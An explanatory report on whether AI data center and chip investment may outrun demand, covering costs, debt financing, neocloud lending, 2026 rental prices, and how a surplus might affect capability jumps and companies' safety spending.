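# AI Compute Overbuild: Surplus Capacity, Capability Overhangs and Safety Incentives

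## What AI computing capacity is, who pays for it and what an overbuild would mean

AI computing capacity, or compute, consists of the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI, and the buildings, networks and power supplies they need. Technology companies are adding to it very fast, partly with borrowed money. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies were heading for nearly $700 billion of AI capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) in 2026.

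Much of that money is spent before the revenue that would repay it comes in. If the revenue never comes, the result will be a compute overbuild, meaning more AI chips than customers will pay for at prices that cover the chips' cost. Investors would be the first to lose money. But the chips would still exist, and somebody might use them to train more capable models far more cheaply than anyone had planned. The firms that had lost money would look for cuts, possibly including the staff and computing time they devote to making their systems safe. Nobody knows whether an overbuild is coming, and in late 2026 many signs pointed to a shortage.

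### Inside an AI data center

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), a market that the American company Nvidia dominates, and rival designs such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, which is most of what a modern AI model requires. Because the designs differ in speed, analysts measure capacity in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the world's AI compute equals about 20 million H100s.

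A chip is of little use alone, so manufacturers mount it in a server with ordinary processors and memory. Operators then wire thousands of servers together, because the chips working on one large model have to exchange results constantly. For recent Nvidia systems, Epoch AI estimates that a server draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, that networking and management equipment multiplies that by 1.14, and that cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it again by 1.4. Together, these bring the total to 2.44 times the power of the GPUs, which therefore take only about 41% of the electricity at full load. Power is scarce enough that the industry measures data centers in watts. One gigawatt would supply very roughly 800,000 American homes.

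Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a data center with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. To combine these figures, Epoch AI spreads the upfront cost over the life of the equipment and adds a normal return on the money. Each dollar spent on servers and networking then has to bring in 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on the building 13 cents. Including running costs, the total is about $8.5 billion a year. Roughly nine-tenths of that is repayment for things the owner has already bought, a sunk cost that switching the machines off would not avoid. Electricity is the largest avoidable cost, at only about $0.6 billion a year under Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and usage.

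### Training, inference and research

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides the life of an AI model into development and deployment. Development centers on training, in which chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. A large training run is a single job that occupies thousands of chips. Deployment consists of inference, which means running the finished model each time a user makes a request. Each request takes little computing, but there are very many of them. Developers usually charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word.

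Customers determine how much inference an AI developer needs, but the developer decides how much training to do. If sales disappoint, it can use some of its idle chips for training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already does something similar within each day by scheduling training around its customers' peak hours, according to an unnamed person cited by Axios.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on research compute with the cost of the final training runs that produced their released models. Those runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two much smaller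 Chinese firms, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to smaller trial runs, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. The sample is only three firms, and the shares measure dollars rather than calculations performed. But the pattern suggests that a developer that suddenly gained many more chips would use much of the added capacity for experiments rather than for one gigantic model.

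### Who builds, who rents and who lends

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a paper by economists at the Bank of Italy, sorts the industry into hardware vendors, cloud providers and AI labs. Splitting the cloud providers into two groups is useful for questions of debt and gives four kinds of firm.

Chip makers such as Nvidia and Broadcom design the processors and leave most of the manufacturing to plants in Asia. Hyperscalers are large technology companies that own cloud data centers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 65% of the world cloud market, and Meta owns data centers on a similar scale, mainly for its own use. Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI chips and little else; the best known is CoreWeave. Frontier developers train the most capable models. The two largest independent ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the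 hardware they use.

The categories overlap. Google designs chips, rents out data centers, trains its own Gemini models and has invested in Anthropic, which rents from Google and competes with it.

Hyperscalers can build with the large profits from their other businesses, but neoclouds lack such profits and borrow instead. To borrow, a neocloud first signs a take-or-pay contract, under which the customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion on such terms, as Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports from the company's share prospectus. The neocloud then takes its contract to a lender. Burch and Margulies (2026), in *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom*, explain that the contract matters more to lenders than the chips do, because chips lose value too quickly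 to be good security. Lenders therefore assess whether the neocloud's customer can pay.

One loan shows how AI computing capacity is paid for. In July 2025, CoreWeave announced that it had arranged to borrow $2.6 billion from a group led by the banks Morgan Stanley and MUFG, to equip itself for a long-term contract with OpenAI (CoreWeave, 2025). The banks lend the money because OpenAI has promised to pay CoreWeave for years. CoreWeave draws on the loan when hardware is due and pays the equipment suppliers, and a good part of the money ends up with the chip maker. The chip maker's sale is then complete, and it can book its profit. The money to repay the banks has to come from people who use OpenAI's products or, until there are enough of them, from OpenAI's investors. It passes through OpenAI and CoreWeave to the banks, which may wait five years for a given dollar to be repaid.

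Repayment can fail at each stage. Large developers' customers can often leave easily. Many of Anthropic's contracts, for example, let the customer cut its usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Lenders have also begun to accept looser terms. CoreWeave's earlier loans of this type were backed by contracts that lasted as long as the debt. Its $2.6 billion loan of August 2026 runs for about five years but is backed by contracts that average three, according to Kirkland (2026), the law firm that advised CoreWeave on the loan. Kirkland sees this as a sign of lenders' confidence in demand for GPUs, but it also means that the last two years of repayment depend on CoreWeave renting out used chips at a decent price.

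Sometimes a chip maker takes on part of the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which a company created for the transaction borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys racks of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits when the racks sell, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that is unprotected and repaid last.

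### What counts as an overbuild

An overbuild exists when owners have installed more capacity than customers would buy at a price that covers its full cost over its working life. Surplus compute is the capacity that sits idle or rents for less than that price.

The gigawatt data center, for example, must earn $8.5 billion a year to repay its owner. Suppose customers will pay only $4 billion a year for all its capacity. The owner keeps it running because that is far more than the $0.9 billion it costs to operate, so turning it off would increase the loss. The building is part of an overbuild even though every chip in it is busy. The owner would shut it down only if customers offered less than this avoidable cost. Identifying an overbuild therefore requires comparing price with cost, because data centers can be full with or without one.

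The cost depends on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI calculates that the same facility costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven. At $10 billion a year in rent, the facility would lose money under the three-year assumption and make money under the seven-year one, so analysts who agree on every price could still disagree about whether it is an overbuild.

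Take-or-pay contracts can also hide an overbuild for a time. A neocloud may keep receiving the full price from a developer that does not need the chips. The developer then bears the loss, which becomes visible when the contract ends or the developer cannot pay.

Falling share prices and difficulty in borrowing can each occur without the other and without a surplus of chips, though people often treat them as evidence of one. CoreWeave's shares lost more than half their value in the second half of 2025, yet at the end of that year the company reported $66.8 billion of expected revenue from signed contracts. Its chief executive said that even older generations of GPU were in short supply, as quoted in Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025*. He has a commercial interest in saying this, so the contracts are better evidence of demand.

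A shortage of finance can leave too few chips to meet demand. Burch and Margulies describe new neoclouds that cannot get started, even though brokers estimate anecdotally that buyers want fifty times the compute on offer. These companies cannot buy chips without borrowing, and they cannot borrow without a signed customer, but many customers will not sign until they see chips in a building.

A surplus of chips can arise without a crash or a credit squeeze. In early 2025, many new AI data centers in China stood idle while Chinese technology shares were rising. SpaceX is a milder case. It owns the developer of the Grok models and built data centers for it, then began renting some of that capacity to other developers. Its deals with Anthropic are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). SpaceX had more capacity than it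 chose to use, but it found tenants, so this was one firm's spare capacity and not an overbuild. The wider market was tight in 2026. Anthropic told investors that compute at short notice cost it significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and buyers would not pay extra for immediate delivery if compute were in surplus.

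### The argument in five claims

The worry that an overbuild would be bad for AI safety depends on five claims. Any of them could be false even if the ones before it are true.

1. **Investment outruns demand.** Builders install more than customers will pay for at a price that covers the cost. This fails if demand keeps up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand for them grows about tenfold.
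2. **Prices fall.** Owners compete for too few customers and the rent on a chip drops toward its running cost. This fails if the surplus never reaches the market, for instance because developers have already paid for it under take-or-pay contracts and keep it for their own research.
3. **Cheap compute raises capability suddenly.** Developers use the surplus to train or run much stronger systems within a short time, a possibility that writers on AI discuss under the name of compute overhang. This fails if something other than chips is holding them back, such as ideas, data or cash, or if they put the chips to use so gradually that nothing jumps.
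4. **Ownership concentrates or scatters.** Bankrupt or frightened owners sell, and the chips end up either with a few rich companies or with many small buyers whom nobody is watching. This fails if lenders extend the loans and the chips stay where they are.
5. **Safety spending falls.** Firms short of money give less staff and compute to testing, alignment research, monitoring and security. This fails if managers protect that work, if customers or governments insist on it, or if cheaper compute lets safety researchers do more with a smaller budget.

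Anyone who gives each claim a four-in-five chance, supposing the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about one chance in three.

That sum somewhat understates the danger, because some of the claims could be true even if others were false. A developer that had lost its lenders could cut its safety budget while every chip in the world was still in use, and a change of ownership could matter without any jump in capability.

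## How investment runs ahead of demand, and the state of AI finances in late 2026

An industry can build too much even if every firm in it decides sensibly, partly because construction is slow. A data center needs land, permits, a grid connection and chips before it earns anything, so its owner has to build for customers who may not arrive for years. If construction takes two years and firms expect demand to double every year, they will expand capacity to four times today's level. If demand instead grows by 50% a year, which would still be very fast, it will reach only 2.25 times today's level, and 44% of the capacity will have no customer. If construction took one year, the same misjudgment would leave 25% unused.

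The time it takes to build also keeps firms from noticing that they are overbuilding. A shortage keeps rents high, which leads more firms to build. The new capacity can't lower rents until it opens, and by then even more is under construction.

### Five firms that each want 30% of a market

Firms can overbuild even if they forecast total demand perfectly, because each also has to guess its own share. For example, five cloud companies might all correctly predict that customers will want 10 gigawatts of capacity in two years. If each expects to win 30% of the market and builds 3 gigawatts, they will build 15 gigawatts in total, 5 more than customers want.

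If customers split evenly between the firms, each firm rents out 2 gigawatts and has 1 left over. Epoch AI's figures imply that a gigawatt has to earn about $8.5 billion a year to repay its owner, so each firm has yearly costs of about $25.5 billion and, if rents hold at that level, revenue of $17 billion. Rents will probably fall, because the owner of an idle gigawatt gains by renting it out for anything above the $0.9 billion a year it costs to run.

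If one of the five firms saw this coming and built only 2 gigawatts, its yearly loss would shrink from $8.5 billion to about $4.9 billion, but its market share would fall from 20% to 14%, assuming customers divide in proportion to capacity. A firm that cares only about this year's profit would build less, but one that expects the market to be worth far more later might not.

How long the surplus lasts depends on how fast demand grows. If all five stop building and demand doubles every year, customers will absorb the extra 5 gigawatts in seven months. If demand grows 20% a year, that will take more than two years.

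The fear of having too little capacity can push firms to build even more. A cloud company without enough chips turns customers away, and some never come back. A frontier developer without enough chips falls behind on its next model. Suppose a firm believes that lacking a gigawatt would cost it twice as much as having one to spare. It should then build any gigawatt that it has more than a one-in-three chance of needing, even if it will probably not need it. (If a spare gigawatt costs 1 and *p* is the chance of needing it, the expected cost is 2*p* without building and 1 − *p* with building, so building is better when *p* is above one-third.)

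### Duplicate orders and borrowed credit

When supplies are scarce, firms often ask several suppliers for the same thing. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes "phantom" data centers, which exist only as applications for power, sometimes filed with several utilities at once. In October, analysts at the research firm Bernstein judged that only about 35% of the planned US data centers were credible, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a roundup of the financial press. The brokers who told Burch and Margulies that buyers wanted fifty times the compute on offer may have been counting some buyers many times.

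Most phantom projects are abandoned before anyone installs a chip, so they don't themselves create surplus compute. The danger is that suppliers and lenders mistake the queue of applications for real demand. Utilities have begun to require more of applicants, which is removing some duplicate applications.

Lenders may not stop an overbuild, even though they gain nothing from winning the market, because they lend against contracts whose value depends on whether the customer can pay. SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, had not completed a single data center by October 2026. It had $430 billion of contracted future revenue, mostly from OpenAI, and needed to raise $174 billion to deliver on those contracts, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Parekh. A lender to one such project can check whether OpenAI could afford that project, but it is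 much harder to check whether OpenAI can afford every project it has signed up for, because that depends on future sales and on investors who have yet to commit.

Sometimes a stronger company backs a weaker borrower. The US Federal Reserve examined these arrangements in its financial stability report of November 13, 2026. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) summarizes the Fed as finding that chip makers often guarantee a minimum resale value for a buyer's GPUs and may also own shares in the buyer. Such a guarantee reassures the lender at little immediate cost to the chip maker. But the lender would claim on it when used chips were cheap, and the chip maker's own sales would probably be falling then too.

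### What the companies are spending

Estimates of capital expenditure in 2026 vary with which companies are included. *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (Reuters, 2026) puts the US technology giants' spending on the AI buildout at more than $700 billion. MacCarthy, citing Bloomberg, gives roughly $750 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. For 2027, Morgan Stanley expects those four plus Oracle and SpaceX to spend about $1.4 trillion, while other analysts expect $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion.

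The research firm Gartner (2026) made the gloomiest widely reported comparison of spending with revenue in a press release of October 14. Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to cover that spending, their financing costs and a 12% return. Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion, a shortfall of $4.9 trillion, and warns that owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of assets.

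The estimate may overstate the shortfall for two reasons. First, a data center that opens in 2030 will earn almost all its revenue after that year, so a count that stops in 2030 includes most of its cost and little of its income. Gartner thinks the 12% return could arrive at the end of 2032 at the earliest. Second, the estimate depends on how much of customers' spending reaches the data centers. According to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026), Gartner assumes that no more than 30% of AI revenue counts toward the data centers, with the rest going to companies that sell models, applications and services. If $3.6 trillion is that 30%, customers would be spending about $12 trillion, and the shortfall would vanish if data centers received 71% of it. They are unlikely to receive that much, but model developers spend heavily on compute, and a modest change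 in the share moves the result by hundreds of billions of dollars.

Much of the money is now borrowed. The Fed found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in the whole of 2023, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports. Such borrowing made up about 31% of the debt that investment-grade companies outside finance issued in 2026. (An investment-grade company is one whose debt the rating agencies consider fairly safe.)

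The Fed also counted commitments that do not appear as debt. Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have yet to start, and have made more than $2 trillion of other commitments in take-or-pay contracts and guarantees of resale value. These totals add up payments due over many years without discounting the later ones, and many of the guarantees will never cost anything, so the totals are not a forecast of losses.

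### Nervous lenders

New borrowing slowed sharply after the summer. Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only $23 billion in September, according to Morgan Stanley figures that 高 reports in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. No AI company issued investment-grade bonds in the United States in September. Investors that month were bidding eagerly for the bonds of banks and industrial firms but were cautious about AI issuers, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026), so general nervousness about corporate debt cannot explain the difference.

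Morgan Stanley's analysts called the slowdown a pause. They pointed out that the largest companies had done most of their borrowing early in the year, and that higher interest rates were forcing smaller projects to renegotiate. Problems with permits, power and local politics were delaying others. By the end of September the year's total was $466 billion, more than double the $216 billion of 2025.

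Later figures weakly support the idea of a pause. If the estimate in EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), published on November 28, counts the same kinds of debt, it implies that companies borrowed another $133 billion in about two months, nearly three times September's pace. But EconoTimes does not identify who made the estimate, and definitions of AI debt vary widely.

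Weaker borrowers were in difficulty by October. CoreWeave had around $50 billion of debt and was losing money. On October 14 its shares fell by more than 15%, and the next day the yield on its bonds due in 2031 passed 16%, a level that usually signals distress. CoreWeave did not have to refinance all its debt at that yield, which would have cost $8 billion a year, against expected 2026 revenue of nearly $13 billion. Much of the debt was not yet due, and lenders with a claim on chips and contracts usually accept lower yields. But it planned $35 billion to $39 billion of capital spending in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue, so it needed lenders to keep lending.

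Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about 10% of the insured sum per year. Reuters translates this into a nearly 63% chance that the company defaults within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier. The premium implies 63% if lenders would recover half their money in a default, but only 39% if they would recover nothing. Insurers also charge extra for bearing risk, so their own estimate of the chance of default is probably lower than the premium implies.

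Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, found no clear trigger for the fall in CoreWeave's bonds, but suggest that interest rates played a part. Unexpectedly high US inflation figures had come out that morning, and the yield on ten-year government bonds briefly passed 5.3%. For lenders, CoreWeave's bonds were a cheap way to express doubt about the whole industry. The company's chief executive told his staff that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of company. A more lasting worry is that CoreWeave leases its data centers for 15 years or more but rents the capacity to customers for shorter periods (*New York Times*, cited by Parekh). If those customers leave, it still owes the rent. Its failure or sale would raise the question of who ends up with the chips.

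Oracle, a much larger company, had trouble too. Banks had arranged about $18 billion of loans for an Oracle data center project in New Mexico and were struggling to sell them to investors. *AI債務市場急凍* (吳, 2026) reports that traders quoted the loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar in September, and cites construction delays, doubts about the power supply and Oracle's growing debts. The rating agency S&P had cut Oracle to the lowest investment-grade rating in July.

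Technology shares had already fallen in October, and on November 5 they had their biggest sell-off in months. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a drop of at least 10% from its peak. Reporters disagreed about the cause. *Tech-stock rout accelerates retreat from the AI trade* (Reuters, 2026) presents the fall as the latest reckoning for the AI sector. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months as data centre backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) links it to the US midterm elections two days earlier, when voters backed limits on data centers. *AI Stock Selloff Gains Steam on Election Fallout* (Laidley, 2026) likewise blames uncertainty about future construction.

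The two explanations have opposite implications for an overbuild. Investors who had lost faith in demand were predicting a surplus, while those who feared that governments would block new data centers were predicting a shortage. A shortage would hurt firms that sell chips and building equipment but help anyone who already owned a working data center. Both explanations may be partly right. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes the year's swings in prices to uncertainty about the pace of construction and about how much AI investment will eventually earn. The elections explain less of what came next. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's record share offering, AI stocks fell around the world again. Dow Jones' *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) attributes the fall to worsening sentiment.

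### The case that demand will keep up

Most direct evidence on use suggests that chips do not lack users, and none of these falls in prices shows otherwise. Morgan Stanley estimates that the world will want 56 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027 and that builders will switch on only 51. For 2028 it expects demand of 86 gigawatts and new supply of 68. MacCarthy, who cites these numbers, still expects a glut. He calls the present shortage temporary and compares AI data centers with railroads and internet networks. His comparison may prove right, but he does not say when the shortage will become a glut or estimate the level of demand that would produce one.

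Obstacles to construction make a surplus less likely. Texas and New York have halted new AI data centers, and the news site Heatmap has counted $260 billion of projects canceled in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis nevertheless expects capacity to double in 2027. If both Morgan Stanley and SemiAnalysis are right, capacity will still fall short of demand after doubling.

Citi analysts put the hyperscalers' backlog, the revenue they expect from signed contracts, at about $1.7 trillion in mid-2026, up 151% in a year, according to Software Strategies Blog. Oracle alone reported $664 billion. Nvidia's data center revenue reached $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July, up 117%. Nvidia's figure is the firmest of these, but it measures what builders bought, which would also be high in an overbuild. Backlogs come closer to measuring what users want, but a few developers account for much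 of them. According to its prospectus, Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion under take-or-pay contracts, equal to about a sixth of Citi's total, though the two figures have different dates.

Much therefore depends on whether developers like Anthropic can earn the money. Anthropic's growth is the strongest evidence that they can. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.1 billion a year earlier. The company reported another $17 billion for the third quarter in its November 2 securities filing, which Fortune summarized in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The growth rates in the filing imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

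The same filing shows that Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The company also went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes. It disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, so Anthropic has to keep growing to meet those commitments.

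Use has grown even faster than revenue. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024 and more than 3,200 trillion in May 2026, a 330-fold increase. Demand for chips has grown more slowly than token use, because developers have found ways to serve each token with much less computing.

Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with demand. A month after its warning about write-downs, Gartner predicted that spending on AI infrastructure would rise by 53% in 2027, to $2.4 trillion, partly because customers' needs were expanding faster than anticipated. That forecast implies nearly $1.6 trillion for 2026, so it must include more spending than the October estimate does. The October shortfall would disappear only if Gartner's revenue forecast were too low by a factor of about 2.4. An error that large would be absurd in most industries, but it is more plausible in AI, where a leading company's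 revenue has just grown twelvefold in a year.

### What one year of building has to earn

The dispute is easier to judge with a smaller calculation than Gartner's, covering only the money spent in 2026, assumed to be $700 billion. The calculation gives the revenue this spending must bring in each year to repay its cost and earn the 12% return that Gartner uses. It uses the formula for a mortgage with equal payments. If the spending is *C*, the return *r* and the life of the assets *n* years, the yearly payment is *C* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup>).

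The annual payment is about 42 cents for each dollar spent, or $291 billion, if everything wears out after three years, and 22 cents, or $153 billion, if everything lasts seven. Buildings last longer than chips. On Epoch AI's figures, the building accounts for roughly a third of a data center's cost, and assuming a 20-year life for that third lowers the payments. Electricity, staff and other running costs add about $17 billion.

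| Revenue needed each year to repay $700 billion | Chips last three years | Chips last seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Everything wears out with the chips | $291 billion | $153 billion |
| A third of the money buys 20-year buildings | $225 billion | $133 billion |
| The same, with running costs | $242 billion | $150 billion |

The data centers being built in 2026 need to bring in roughly $150 billion to $240 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, and data center owners receive only part of it. They also earn income from OpenAI, which pays for a great deal of compute, and from the many businesses that rent chips directly. Meta hopes to recover its investment largely through advertising, which would not appear in any count of AI sales.

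How alarming this is depends almost entirely on revenue growth. If Anthropic's revenue kept rising by 47% a quarter, it would pass $150 billion a year in about two quarters and $242 billion in a little over three. At 12% a quarter, still fast for a company of its size, it would take seven quarters to reach $150 billion and eleven to reach $242 billion. By then, chips that last three years would be close to retirement.

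That amount covers only the investment made in 2026. If the six largest spenders do invest $1.4 trillion in 2027, they will need another $300 billion to $485 billion a year on the same assumptions, on top of what they still need for the 2026 investment. A revenue slowdown that would barely affect an older industry could leave the AI industry well short of what it needs.

### A pause in lending or a surplus of chips

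Credit and share prices can both fall without any surplus of chips, so the terms on which customers rent chips are better evidence of whether the industry faces a pause in financing or a surplus. If financing has paused but demand is strong, customers will renew expiring contracts at rents that still repay the owner, and pay extra for chips available immediately. In a surplus, they will leave or renew only at a steep discount, and developers will start to sublet capacity they have reserved. Falling rents on older chips don't prove there is a surplus, because those chips get cheaper even in a shortage once better ones arrive.

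The reason a project failed also matters. In October, Microsoft withdrew from a data center that the neocloud Nscale was to build near London. The site is unlikely to get grid power before the 2030s, which reflects a shortage of electricity. A customer walking away from a finished, powered building would be much better evidence of a surplus.

By these tests, the troubles of late 2026 look like a pause. Reuters still described the supply of Nvidia's processors as tight on the day CoreWeave's bond yield passed 16%, and Anthropic was paying more for compute at short notice than under long contracts. The pause was also uneven, because Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could keep building while neoclouds could not. Morgan Stanley estimated that those four companies held more cash than debt.

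But a pause in funding can produce a surplus. Developers pay for part of their compute with investors' money, so if investors stop funding them, demand for compute falls. Lending to data centers largely stops at the same time, which limits new supply, but most buildings already under construction will still open. Demand could therefore fall faster than supply for a while.

How far it would fall depends on how much of today's demand customers are paying for. Customers pay for most of Anthropic's demand, since the company's revenue covered about 97% of its operating costs in the third quarter. Demand is less clear in other cases, because chip makers and cloud companies have invested in the firms that buy from them. In his foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, warns that such circular financing makes intrinsic demand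 hard to gauge. Long contracts add to the difficulty. The contracts behind CoreWeave's August 2026 loan average three years, so many of its customers will not have to decide whether they still want the chips until about 2029.

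## How cheap surplus AI chips can become, and for how long

If demand fell short, rents could drop a long way before any owner had a reason to switch a chip off. The purchase price is a sunk cost, so an owner short of customers gains from any rent above what it would save by switching the chip off. The same is true after a bankruptcy, because whoever takes over the chip faces the same running costs.

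### What one chip costs to own and to run

The B300 is a chip from Nvidia's current Blackwell generation, and many buyers get it in racks of 72 called the GB300 NVL72. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts about 24,000 of these chips in 50 megawatts of capacity. Each chip therefore needs about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, and a gigawatt would supply about 480,000. Spread over that many chips, Epoch AI's costs for a gigawatt data center come to roughly $50,000 per chip for servers and networking and $29,000 for the building. Epoch AI's costs are averages, so the hourly figures below are approximate.

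| One B300 chip | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|
| Servers and networking, repaid with a normal return | 1.38 |
| Building, repaid the same way | 0.43 |
| Electricity | 0.14 |
| Staff, repairs and other running costs | 0.07 |
| **Rent that repays everything** | **2.02** |
| **Rent at which the owner switches the chip off** | **0.21** |

Rent can fall almost 90% below the level that repays the chip's owner before the owner would switch the chip off. The electricity figure is equivalent to about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour for a chip running at full power. Doubling that price would raise the switch-off rent to only 35 cents.

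The $2.02 rent that new chips must earn is less certain than the 21-cent switch-off point. It assumes a paying tenant for every hour of the year, but if the chips are rented only 80% of the time, the owner needs about $2.53. Construction may also cost more than Epoch AI thinks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt costs about $50 billion, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). At that cost, the owner needs about $2.60. Nvidia also warned in August that prices of some servers would rise by more than 15% because memory had become so expensive, according to *Nvidia says it's raising some prices more than 15%* (Morganbesser, 2026). More expensive equipment raises the rent that new chips must earn but does not change the switch-off point.

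If a neocloud that leases its building could hand back the space and stop paying for it, it would switch the chip off once the price fell to about 64 cents. CoreWeave's long leases oblige it to pay anyway, so it should keep running the chip until the price falls to 21 cents.

Rents in late 2026 were far above any of these levels, at least on short contracts. Cape Fear Advisors compared revenue per megawatt across contracts of different lengths. At 480 chips per megawatt, its figures work out to about $9.50 per chip-hour for CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months. Recent three-year contracts at IREN, another company that rents out AI chips, bring in more than $4.75, and a handful of five-year contracts bring in between $2.30 and $4.45. This conversion is rough because the contracts cover different chips and not every company counts megawatts the same way.

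Owners accept less on long contracts partly because the income is secure and helps them borrow. But a gap this wide also suggests that owners expect rents to fall, since few would lock in $4 for five years if they thought they could keep charging $9.50.

### Rents from 2023 to December 2026

Chips were scarce in 2023 and into 2024. Providers then installed more, and rents fell as they competed to keep their machines rented. By October 2025 a one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month. Most observers expected the price to keep dropping as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived.

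It rose instead, passing $2 in late January 2026 and reaching $2.35 in March. Demand grew quickly, especially from AI agents that work through long, multi-step tasks. Supply also tightened, because the jump in memory prices made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or dropped their projects. SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, and half had none left. Customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a B200, a slightly older chip than the B300. SemiAnalysis also helps arrange rentals, so it sees real prices but benefits from a busy market.

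Comparisons of rental prices over time must use one measure, because measures for the same chip can differ widely. In mid-October 2026, an index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised prices are less reliable, since most capacity is rented through private contracts and providers often update their price lists late.

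Rents began to fall in the autumn. Ornn, which compiles an index from completed rental deals, recorded declines for three Nvidia chips. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) reproduces its figures. The peak rents in this table are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Chip | Date of peak | Peak rent per hour | Rent in late November | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
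| B300 | Mid-October | $14.30 | $10.87 | 24% |
| B200 | November 8 | $9.95 | $9.07 | 9% |
| H200 | November 11 | $7.77 | $6.53 | 16% |

SpaceX also cut its asking price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15–$15.50 per chip-hour to $10–$12, according to a November 24 SemiAnalysis client note cited by Parekh. Large customers were already paying about that much. Google's contract, for example, costs $920 million a month for the equivalent of about 110,000 GPUs, according to Digital Citizen's *SpaceX signs massive Google compute deal*. That is roughly $11.50 per chip-hour. Small customers had been paying a premium because chips were scarce, and SpaceX could no longer charge it.

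According to the same note, Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's price at the time. SpaceX would have little reason to offer next year's capacity at a discount now if it expected rents to recover.

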